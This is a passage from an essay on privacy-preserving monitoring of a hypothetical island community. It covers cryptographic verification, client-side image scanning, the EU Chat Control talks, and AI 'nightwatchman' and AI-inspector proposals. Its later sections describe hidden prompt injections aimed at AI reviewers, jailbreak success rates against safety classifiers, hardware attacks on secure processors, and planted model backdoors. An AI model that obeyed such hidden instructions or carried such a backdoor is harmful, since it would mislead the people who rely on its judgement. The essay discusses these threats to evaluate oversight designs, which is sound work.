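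When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the counts varied around 1,200 about as much as chance would predict. The test easily detected three fakes: one with the cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one missing a steel cube. It did less well when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine object would differ that much from the reference about 1.3 per cent of the time, so Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or more repetitions for such small changes.

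They also worked out the odds when there are many objects. Suppose the host presents *n* objects, including one trusted reference, and a mismatched detector escapes notice with probability *β*. His best strategy is to fake all the others, and he succeeds with a probability of at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten objects and *β* = 0.1, that is 19 per cent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

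In 2018 Areg Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported testing a different method, which can also distinguish isotopes, on mock warheads containing depleted uranium. Neither group tested a real warhead. Both methods show only that an object matches a reference, so if the reference is a dummy, dummies like it will pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks, since a country is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on.

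*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to track declared warheads using cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A country hands over a scrambled record that reveals nothing, and can later prove particular facts about it. It cannot alter the record in the meantime without being found out. Tern Island's laboratory could hand over its stock records in this form each week. An inspector might later ask to open a few entries at random, and the technicians could not rewrite them beforehand without being caught.

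### A box with two lights

An older approach is the information barrier, a sealed device that takes all the necessary measurements but shows only a green or red light. It suits Tern Island better than neutron beams do. An inspector could put a swab from the laboratory bench into a box that tests for the genetic sequences of twenty forbidden viruses. The box would show a red light if it found one, and the inspector would learn nothing about the sheep vaccine.

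Both sides have reason to distrust an information barrier, according to Physics World, because an inspector could use it to siphon off secret data and a weapon's owner could rig it to pass harmless objects as warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers complicate inspections and are hard to certify and authenticate.

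Random choice helps here too. The two sides could build ten identical boxes, and the inspector could pick one for the test and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the islanders had rigged one box, she would have only a one-in-ten chance of using it. The islanders would keep the box she used, since it might still hold their data.

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

A laboratory that orders DNA may want to keep its research secret. The authority may also want to keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, because the list would help an attacker. SecureDNA, a screening system designed by Carsten Baum, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, keeps both secret.

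The supplier's computer cuts an order into short overlapping stretches and turns each one into a number *x*. It raises *x* to a secret random power *r* and sends the result to the system's key servers. They raise it to their own secret power *k* and return it, and the supplier then removes *r*:

((*x*^*r*)^*k*)^(1/*r*) = *x*^*k*.

The system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from *x*^*k* to *x*. Its operators have already computed *x*^*k* for every sequence on the dangerous list, so the supplier's result matches an entry only if the stretch of DNA does. This lets the supplier check an order without showing it to the key servers or seeing the list. Several servers each hold part of *k*, so none of them can test guesses alone.

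Garfinkel's bank-robber search could help catch an attacker who splits an order among several companies. Each supplier would list the customers who had bought any piece of a listed pathogen, and the joint calculation would reveal only the customers on more than one supplier's list. Honest virus researchers would turn up often and have to explain themselves, but most laboratories would not appear.

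### Scanning messages for images of child abuse

The same ideas apply to searching people's private messages for forbidden images. Companies turn each image into a perceptual hash, a short code that stays roughly the same if someone resizes or crops the picture, and compare it with the codes of known abuse images. A company can do this easily when it can read the messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read them, so the check has to happen on a user's phone. This is called client-side scanning.

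In August 2021 Apple announced the most careful design, for photos that users were about to upload to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list and attach a sealed voucher, but the result would be hidden even from the phone. Apple split the key to the vouchers in much the same way as the number 7 was split in the earlier example, but with a curve that needed about thirty points instead of two. Each matching photo supplied one point, so Apple could not open any vouchers until there were about thirty matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone. An image could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied it.

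Apple said its tests had produced three false matches among 100 million photos, and it planned for one in a million to be safe. Someone with 100,000 photos would then have an average of 0.1 false matches, and the chance of reaching thirty by accident would be roughly

0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶³.

This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody causes them on purpose. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the matching software from Apple's devices and made different images that produced the same code. Apple said that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks. It postponed the plan that September and had abandoned it by December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

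Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and a dozen other security researchers criticised client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). According to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), they concluded that it is in effect bulk interception spread across every device. A scanner built for uploads could later also search notes and pictures that a phone's owner has shown to nobody. Governments could also demand that companies add other material to the scanner's list, such as banned political images, and users could not tell because the list consists of codes.

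Apple's design partly addresses this criticism. It strictly limited what staff could see, and its two-country rule would have made it harder for one government to corrupt the list. But the rule was Apple's own policy, and a law could have overridden it.

The European Union has been arguing about such scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed that authorities could order services to search for abuse images and grooming, even on encrypted services. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, considered dropping compulsory orders in October 2025, and it dropped them that November. A temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it. In July the Council revived the law until April 2028, although members of the Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against it. Encrypted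 services such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The permanent law is still in dispute. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the Parliament wants companies to search only particular users, and only with a judge's permission. The Parliament would also limit searches to known images, while at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming too. Talks on 29 September ended without agreement on scanning private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

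By late November the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The journalist Markus Reuter reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) that the German bar association warned this could allow client-side scanning. On 2 December there was still no deal, and the talks were due to end on 8 December.

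More than 600 scientists wrote to the EU that week to support targeted searches, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They argued that matching known images is easy to evade and could lead to false accusations. They also said that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. If Tern Island's people sent 60,000 messages a day and software wrongly flagged 2 per cent, someone would have to read about 1,200 innocent messages daily. The scientists compared scanning before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes.

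The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, disagrees. It says that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. Its head of policy told TechRadar that abuse images are too widespread for searches of individual suspects to be enough. The charity has a good case on known images, where the software only compares images with a fixed list. Its case is much weaker for grooming, because detecting it requires interpreting a conversation to tell whether an adult is being kind to a child or preparing to abuse her.

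Matching also detects only pictures of abuse, so it would do nothing for the farmer's niece unless somebody photographed her. It may lead the police to someone who is also hurting a child, but it cannot recognise a new victim, because her pictures are not on any list.

### Where the guarantees stop

All of these methods need an exact rule. A box can test for twenty listed viruses, but the technicians' altered virus may not resemble any of them closely enough to be detected. A swab also can't reveal what a person means to do with a virus that has peaceful uses.

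The samples and records also have to be genuine. The technicians could give the inspector a swab from a clean bench, and the box would correctly show a green light. To prevent this, the inspector has to take the swab herself, which puts a stranger back in the laboratory. Even then, testing the laboratory does not check the island's barns.

The authority might also change what it searches for. Garfinkel describes a method by Joshua Kroll that lets an agency prove it is applying the rule the public approved without publishing the rule's details. The method would expose an official who secretly added the church's hymns to a search list, but it would not stop the authority from adding them openly through a new law. Trask and colleagues admit that their tools are morally neutral, and that people must always ask whom an arrangement is ideal for. For example, someone could use perfectly encrypted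 data to learn how to manipulate people.

The island's council could have a veto over changes to the list, but it might then block a search that would expose one of its members. Requiring the consent of a court in which many communities had a say would be safer, though the elders would still have to trust that court.

### Which parts of the harm floor could work this way?

A private check works best where a breach comes down to a date, a count or someone's presence.

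| Rule | Fact that a private check could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No killing | Everyone on the register is alive or has a death certificate from an outside doctor | A killing that looks like a natural death |
| No captivity | Everyone over twelve came to this year's private interview | A captive too frightened to speak |
| No child marriage | No child appears as a spouse in the marriage register or as a mother in the birth register | An unregistered marriage without a child |
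| No slavery | Every worker's wages go into an account in her own name | A worker whose employer makes her hand the money over |
| No torture or beating | Almost nothing without an examination | Most cases |

Child marriage is probably the harm best suited to this kind of check. A calculation could compare mothers' dates of birth with their children's and report only the cases in which the mother was under sixteen when she gave birth, so the authority would learn nothing about the other families. In Texas, such a check might have identified some of the underage mothers on the sect's ranch without the state removing hundreds of other children, if someone had registered the births honestly.

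The yearly private interviews could work similarly. Each of the 2,400 people due to attend would use a card that proved, without giving a name, that its holder lived on the island and had not already come that year. If only 2,399 came, the authority would know that one person was missing but not who. The authority and the court could then unlock the missing name with the split key from the earlier example, and the council could not prevent it. The outsider who met each person would still have to make sure that the niece's cousin had not come in her place.

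The nurse still has to examine the four-year-old to find out whether his bruises came from a rod or a fall, because no calculation can determine that. Cryptography cannot erase whatever else she learns about his family.

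## What changes if an AI does the monitoring?

An AI could in principle examine the boy, report one fact to the shared authority and delete the rest, whereas nobody can make the nurse forget what she learns about his family. An AI could also read every letter on every island, which no staff of human inspectors could manage. Whether communities ended up with more privacy or less would depend on the AI's instructions and who could change them.

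### A nightwatchman in every settlement

Nozick's nightwatchman state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, gives that job to a superintelligent AI in settlements around other stars. The paper starts from the libertarian hope that people will one day set off and found whatever societies they like, but concludes that nobody should leave the solar system with complete freedom to govern themselves.

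Distance rules out a central police force. If settlers conquered a neighbouring galaxy, others might not hear of it for millions of years, and would then have little reason to fight a war to punish them. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Every probe would therefore carry its own AI nightwatchman, which would remain stronger than anyone in the settlement and stop further probes from leaving without a copy of it.

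The nightwatchman would enforce a short list of prohibitions and otherwise leave the settlers to govern themselves. Settlers could not seize other people's resources, burn up stars in a race to claim more, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or do anything that might destroy the universe. The main example of the last danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether physics allows anyone to trigger it.

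Forethought expects the surveillance to be fairly extensive, since the nightwatchman must detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it. The nightwatchman would plausibly have to monitor every large industrial facility and audit how people use their computers. Forethought compares this with Bostrom's freedom tags but hopes that nobody will need to watch individuals. Checks could be stricter for graver dangers. An authority can tolerate some evasion of galactic taxes, but it can't be lax in monitoring for vacuum decay, which could destroy the universe.

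That second standard is very high. Forethought imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems, which makes at least 10¹⁵ systems. To keep the expected number of failures below one, each system's chance of failing over its entire history would have to be less than one in 10¹⁵. With a thousand islands, each island's chance would only have to be less than one in a thousand.

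Copying one design everywhere creates a different danger, because all the copies share its faults. Suppose a design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every settlement uses it, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. With ten independent designs, a total failure becomes almost impossible, but the chance that at least one design fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

A single failure is enough to defeat a ban on weapons that could kill everyone, so one thoroughly tested design is safer there. For a rule against torture, ten designs are probably better, because a flaw in one would still leave about nine-tenths of communities protected. An archipelago could therefore have good reason to use different systems for its two rules.

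Forethought would not trust any present government with this much power, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit, perhaps using structured transparency. It writes that if strong guarantees of a narrow remit prove impossible, "we would probably oppose it".

The list can change, which makes this condition harder to meet. Under the proposal, "legitimate authorities" could send every nightwatchman a new prohibition, for example after a universal vote. Such updates would be useful if someone discovered another way to destroy the universe. But even a proof that the AI obeys its list would not stop a majority from banning Tern Island's form of worship. The guarantee therefore has to cover how the list is amended as well as whether the AI obeys it.

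*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI for the Earth, to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of dangerous rivals to itself. States would still deal with single murders. The AI would use "minimally intrusive surveillance", which should make armies easy enough to detect, though germs are harder. It would monitor the technicians on Tern Island but not the farmer. Only a consensus of the major powers could change its duties. In one variant, one system chooses an action, another checks that it is within the remit, and a third carries it out.

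### Forbidding torture and slavery

The nightwatchman idea also appears briefly in a space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, though Forethought notes that others had similar ideas earlier. The United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 in this scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it.

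The supplement would also forbid torture and slavery throughout space, which makes it closer to a harm floor than Forethought's list is. It concedes that working out the precise bounds might take "non-trivial reflection" by a superintelligent AI. Someone would have to decide what counts as a negative experience, and whether a bad experience is acceptable when a very good life depends on it. A monk who stays awake to pray for three nights and a prisoner whose guards keep him awake may feel much the same. The difference is that the monk consented, though his upbringing may have made refusal unthinkable.

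It is also unclear what counts as slavery. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* supports the scenario's universal rights but objects to letting people sell their shares of space, because a few rich owners could end up with most of it permanently. The essay argues that since we already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, we could also forbid them to sell the resources that will determine how long they live. The argument is reasonable, but if a ban on slavery covered such sales, an AI enforcing it might have to examine every large sale of property.

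Leaving these definitions to the AI would let it make the rules as well as monitor compliance with them. An AI wise enough to settle what torture is could probably settle many other moral questions, and it would be odd to call a community self-governing if it had to accept all the answers. One of the scenario's writers accepts that making an AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult. An archipelago would be safer writing a list of clear cases, such as beating a captive or keeping him awake, and letting a human court with members from many communities decide the doubtful ones.

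### Suffering inside computers

A rule against torture becomes much harder to enforce if computers can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that conscious states could in principle occur in silicon as well as in a brain. If they are right, someone on Tern Island could torture people in a barn containing only machines.

Most of the methods that might save the farmer's niece would fail for a digital victim, which appears in no headcount, has no bruises and cannot board a ferry. Its owner also controls whether it can send a message. The authority could learn from the electricity bill that somebody was running a lot of computation, but not what the computation was. Forethought makes this point about two traders who agree to run different kinds of minds for each other. From space, a computer full of blissful minds looks about the same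 as one running copies of a particular man.

An inspector would therefore have to look at the computation itself, which is a large step because people keep their letters, accounts and diaries on computers. An authority that tracks chips to prevent superintelligence can ignore small machines, but those machines might be enough to run minds that someone could treat cruelly. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to do what a human brain does. A single H100 chip can perform roughly that many, so someone might be able to run sixteen human-scale minds, or many more animal-like ones, without any inspection under the sixteen-chip limit in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. Carlsmith's estimate concerns ability and not consciousness, so the number of conscious minds could also be zero.

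The inspector might also be unable to recognize a suffering program, because a program trained on human writing can describe agony without feeling any, and one that does suffer may be unable to say so. Computers can also process encrypted data without decrypting it, although slowly, so an owner could hide a mind from someone who had copied everything on the machine. To prevent that, the authority would have to restrict private computing.

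If an authority searched every home computer today, people would lose a great deal of privacy, and the authority still would not know how to recognise a victim. It could more reasonably start with the large data centres it already inspects and ask their operators to declare any attempt to build systems that feel pain. This would miss cruel hobbyists, though they have far fewer chips than a large data centre.

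### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector's main advantage over cryptography is that it could answer questions that have no exact rule. It could read four hundred pages of laboratory notes and judge whether two technicians, who never name what they are making, are trying to help a sheep virus spread between people. A sealed box can only make exact checks, such as comparing a swab with twenty listed viruses.

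Ilia Shumailov and colleagues set out the general idea in 2025 in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. They argue that a capable AI model could serve as the trusted third party to whom people show their secrets. It would work under fixed limits on what goes in and what comes out, with control over where information can flow, and would keep no memory from one task to the next. On Tern Island, an inspection could go like this:

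1. The authority and the islanders agree on a model and a question, and each keeps a digital fingerprint of both so that neither can swap them unnoticed.
2. They load the model onto a machine with no connection to the outside.
3. The technicians feed in their notebooks, and an inspector checks that no pages are missing.
4. The model gives one of three answers: no concern, concern, or unable to tell. A simple circuit blocks anything else.
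5. Both sides watch someone destroy the machine's memory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "AI-powered zero-knowledge work" and gives the example of an "Evaluation Bot" that handles sensitive data but outputs only a non-sensitive result. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that the method could be ready in one to four years. It rates staff interviews and whistleblower protections as highly feasible, and says they could be ready in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that an inspector with a perfect set of tests might still be unable to run them confidentially, or might not know about a hidden system that needed testing. Similarly, an inspector on the islands might not know about equipment hidden in a barn.

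Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the model reports a concern and then loses everything it read, the technicians have no evidence to respond to. A written explanation would help them, but it could leak their research to the authority. One solution is to leave a sealed copy of the notebooks on the island, with the key split between the council and a court. To appeal, the technicians could ask the court to open the copy.

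People will also write text to manipulate the AI monitor. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews, some in white text on a white background. The technicians could hide instructions in their notebooks the same way. An inspector who knows about this method can look for white text, but an instruction can also be disguised as an ordinary sentence.

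The machine itself may not be secure. Chipmakers sell processors designed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner, and a forgetful inspector could run on one. In October 2025 computer scientists at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small company described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such processors made by Intel and AMD. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to place a device between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access, which the host of an inspection always has. Building several identical machines and letting the human inspector choose one would help, as it does with the sealed boxes, if she then keeps it in sight.

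### Does it matter if only a machine reads the letters?

Suppose an AI read every letter on Tern Island and reported only those that mentioned a captive. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known argument that this would not reduce anyone's privacy. He was writing in *The Washington Post* in December 2005, just after Americans learned that the National Security Agency was intercepting communications without warrants. There was so much data that computers had to sift it first. Posner argued that this sifting could not invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it protected people by keeping most of their messages from intelligence officers.

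Using an AI can avoid some of the harm that monitoring does to privacy. A woman who writes to her sister about a miscarriage mainly wants to keep it from her neighbours and from officials who might judge her. If a program scans the letter and then deletes the scan, none of them finds out. Most people would prefer that to a postmaster opening the envelope.

However, the point about sentience is weaker than it was in 2005, and not only because a future computer might be conscious. The woman fears that an official will tell someone about the letter or use it against her, and a program could do either without having feelings. The programs Posner described looked for names and telephone numbers, but a modern one can infer from an ordinary letter that the writer is pregnant, in debt or losing her faith. In their 2011 book on the law of artificial agents, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that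 a company can know information held by its software, just as it can know what its employees know. On that view, if an authority's AI has read the letter, the authority has read it too.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. The islanders would be in a similar position if the authority could alter the AI's instructions overnight. Even if the AI looked only for captives for thirty years, the islanders would know that a new official could tell it to look for heretics, and some would be careful about what they said.

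*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's scenario. According to the critique, governments would have physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, in readable form, when businesses and politicians rely on AI for most of their work. The scenario promises that companies will not retain some users' data, but this promise covers computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s, with a weaker, probabilistic version for another 100 million. Up to 100 billion would have no such protection, so the full promise would cover about one part in a million. The critique also notes that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from leaving the agreement but none to stop it from dropping the promise.

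One of the scenario's writers replied that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and that surveillance would probably be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries control advanced AI. He also asked whether the risk of a government turning authoritarian is an objection to every plan. It is, but it applies more strongly to plans that build the means of surveillance first. Another commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that any plan which avoids concentrating power has a very similar alternative that doesn't, and that the governments carrying out the plan would always prefer the alternative.

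An archipelago could reduce the domination by making the instructions hard to change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that officials want the AI to do something abusive. If they can change it alone, the chance that this happens within fifty years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If they also need the consent of a court and of an assembly of communities, and each would agree to an abusive change one time in five, the yearly chance falls to 0.04 per cent and the fifty-year chance to about 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that the three bodies decide independently, but after a plague, when officials would be most likely to ask for such a change, all three might panic together.

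### How often AI gets people wrong

Machine reading protects the islanders only if it rarely passes their letters to a human by mistake. Current systems are very accurate at some narrow tasks. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to compare more than 3.1 million faces with lists of wanted people, and reported ten false alerts, or about one per 310,000 faces. A camera with the same false-alert rate that scanned all 3,000 islanders every day would wrongly flag someone about once every hundred days.

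Errors can be much more common in other conditions, and they affect some groups more than others. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of a system that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database falsely matched 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. *The Guardian* reported that police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. So people may be able to change an AI's error rate without rewriting its instructions.

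Interpreting what people write is harder than matching faces. Many American schools use Gaggle, a service that scans pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. A one-third success rate would still be excellent in the search for plotters, but these figures don't include pupils in real trouble whom the software missed.

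Some of the most careful measurements of AI monitoring concern people's conversations with AI. In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the chatbot from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

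At that rate, an AI reading Tern Island's 60,000 daily messages would flag about 30 innocent ones, compared with 1,200 at the 2 per cent error rate in the earlier example. Over a year, an official would still read about 11,000 innocent messages, or between three and four for each islander. The misses are more worrying for a technology restriction. If a plotter has a 4.4 per cent chance of success on each attempt and makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

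1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

The authority could ban him after a few failures, but he could open another account. An AI that misses one case in twenty might still help enforce a harm floor, because even a moderate chance of discovery deters many abusers. Nobody has shown that an AI could detect the abuse in the farmhouse nearly that accurately. It would have to distinguish a punishment from a quarrel, even after the farmer learned to lower his voice.

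### What anyone can prove about an AI

A low error rate in tests is much weaker than the guarantee Forethought wants. Mathematicians can prove that some conventional software does what it should. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the specification describes the right behavior. Engineers could probably write a similar proof for a program that limits an AI inspector to three answers or erases the inspector's memory.

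Large AI models are different because no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and a proof would have to cover their combined effect. It would also need a mathematical definition of "stays within its remit". In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 very small models, but those models only had to pick the largest of a few numbers, which is a far simpler task than judging a laboratory notebook.

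A hostile developer could also plant a backdoor in the model, a secret way to make it give a chosen answer. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that whoever trains a classifier can plant one that no efficient test would find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An outsider may need little access to plant one. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. Their backdoor only made the model write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input, but a community would fear one that made the inspector overlook a rival's laboratory.

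*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* wants the major powers to be able to verify that nobody has put a backdoor in the AI and that its training followed the rules they agreed. The paper says this may be too much to expect and would accept a process that they mostly trust. That could be enough for a system with little power. Tern Island could let an AI read the laboratory's notebooks inside a sealed machine, because a flawed model there can do little worse than give a wrong answer, which a court can review. But a nightwatchman can't be sealed in, because it has to be able to overpower anyone who breaks the rules, so a flaw in its judgement could be as dangerous to the islanders as the technicians' virus.

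## When is monitoring without suspicion justified?

Most of the checks described so far fall on people whom nobody suspects. The yearly interviews on Tern Island would cover 2,400 people to find one captive, and an AI that searched letters for signs of a plot would mostly read about everyday matters. A police officer who wants to search a house usually has to explain why he suspects the person who lives there. An authority that checks everyone cannot do that, so it needs another justification.

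Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. It has four steps:

1. *Legitimate aim*: the government is pursuing a purpose that can justify limiting the right.
2. *Suitability*: the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. *Necessity*: no less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well.
4. *Balance*: the benefit is large enough to justify the harm.

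A measure has to pass all four. Ethicists use similar lists. The philosopher Kevin Macnish, for example, has adapted the conditions for a just war to surveillance.

### Laboratory sensors and home cameras

Suppose the shared authority proposes two measures for a thousand islands like Tern Island. One would put sensors in every biology laboratory to test the air and drains for listed viruses and record when someone runs an incubator. The other would put a camera in every home, with an AI that shows officials only what it flags as suspicious.

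Monitoring without suspicion needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing a plague or freeing a captive. The authority has to say which aim it is pursuing, because "public safety" would cover almost anything. It could not install cameras to catch burglars, since it enforces only two rules.

Courts usually consider a measure *suitable* if it makes some contribution to its aim. The sensors would, although they could miss an altered virus or a project in a barn. Cameras would find the farmer's niece if they covered outbuildings, but they would do little to prevent a plague unless people could make the weapon at home.

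*Necessity.* An annual inspection is less intrusive than a sensor but could miss a project that takes two months. Sensors are therefore necessary in laboratories that can grow viruses, but not in a school with a few microscopes. The cameras are harder to judge because private interviews and clinic visits intrude much less but would find fewer victims. If an alternative has to work *equally well*, the most thorough surveillance will nearly always count as necessary, because milder methods can't match it.

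Writing about self-defence in 2012, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that if one option does more harm than a milder one, the extra danger it removes must justify the extra harm. Suppose 15 of Tern Island's 750 homes are abusive, and that interviews, nurses and complaints would uncover nine of them while cameras would uncover 13. The cameras would find four more abusive homes but film 735 innocent ones, or about 184 for each extra case. Before accepting that, the authority should find out how many of the four a second nurse would uncover.

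*Balance.* The sensors would monitor about 2,000 technicians at work. The cameras would film three million people eating, praying and quarrelling, and would probably make many of them warier of one another. The sensors pass this step fairly easily. The cameras fail it when used to enforce the harm floor. They also fail it when used to enforce the technology restriction, unless there is good evidence that someone could make a banned weapon at home.

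### Searches without a suspect

American courts usually ask whether a search is "reasonable" instead of going through the four steps, but they weigh many of the same things. In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Roland Camara was living in the back of the ground-floor premises he rented. Camara refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on the warrant.

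However, the city did not have to suspect Camara's home in particular to get a warrant. A judge could issue an "area warrant" based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building, or the condition of the neighbourhood. The justices said that looking for stolen goods, by contrast, would never justify searching a whole city. They gave three reasons for treating housing inspections differently: the public had long accepted such inspections, no other method was likely to find hazards such as faulty wiring, and the inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime.

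An area warrant is useful even if any judge would grant it, because it shows the occupant that the law requires an inspection, how far the inspector may go, and that the inspector has proper authority. Without one, Camara could find this out only by refusing the inspection and risking six months in jail.

The three reasons support laboratory inspections better than they support home visits to look for abuse. Captivity, like faulty wiring, can't be seen from the street, but looking for it is very personal and is aimed at finding a crime. The authority could use an area warrant to check whether every outbuilding has a door that opens from the inside, but it would need more than an area warrant to question a family about how they discipline their children.

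Businesses have less protection. *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same day as Camara's case, required a warrant for commercial premises too if the owner refused entry. The Court later made an exception for "closely regulated" industries such as liquor, firearms and mining. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended the exception to a Brooklyn junkyard, where five plainclothes officers had arrived without a warrant and found stolen cars.

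Under *Burger*, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. The inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and in *Burger* they were, because stolen cars can pass through a junkyard quickly. The law must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope. A virus laboratory would meet the first two conditions more easily than a junkyard, since technicians can sterilise a bench in an hour. The justices also repeated an earlier remark that a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power should not be exempt from such inspections merely because it is new.

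The exception can spread to more industries, though. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that junkyards were not closely regulated "unless most New York City businesses are". According to a note published with the ruling, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in 1992. An archipelago could limit the problem by listing the covered industries in its founding agreement, so that officials could not extend the exception to bakeries, for example, just by regulating them.

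### Consent as the price of help

Barbara James, a mother in New York City, received welfare payments for her young son. In May 1969 a caseworker wrote to say she would visit their home the following week. James offered to provide any relevant information somewhere else, but the city stopped her payments. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city.

The majority said that the visit was not a search, because James could refuse it and lose only her benefits. They thought that even if it was a search, it was reasonable, because it was meant to help a dependent child, James had several days' notice, and the rules forbade forced entry, snooping and visits outside working hours. But twelve other recipients had sworn that caseworkers most often came without notice.

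Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that the real question was whether the government could use its payments to "buy up" constitutional rights. He doubted that anyone would treat a rich cotton farmer this way for taking a subsidy. He wanted inspectors to get a warrant if a mother objected.

Douglas's objection is especially serious in an archipelago, where the authority may control things that nobody can do without. If Tern Island could get antibiotics only by accepting cameras, its consent would mean very little. A condition is easier to defend when it addresses a risk that the benefit creates. It is fair to ask a laboratory that orders viral DNA to accept a sensor, because the DNA creates the risk that the sensor monitors. Taking asthma medicine does not make a family more dangerous, so this argument would not justify monitoring them as a condition of getting it.

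### Intercepting everyone's messages

After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American and British surveillance in 2013, journalists and campaigners challenged Britain's interception of internet traffic. In the resulting case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that bulk interception could be lawful without reasonable suspicion, since it is meant to discover unknown threats rather than investigate a known suspect.

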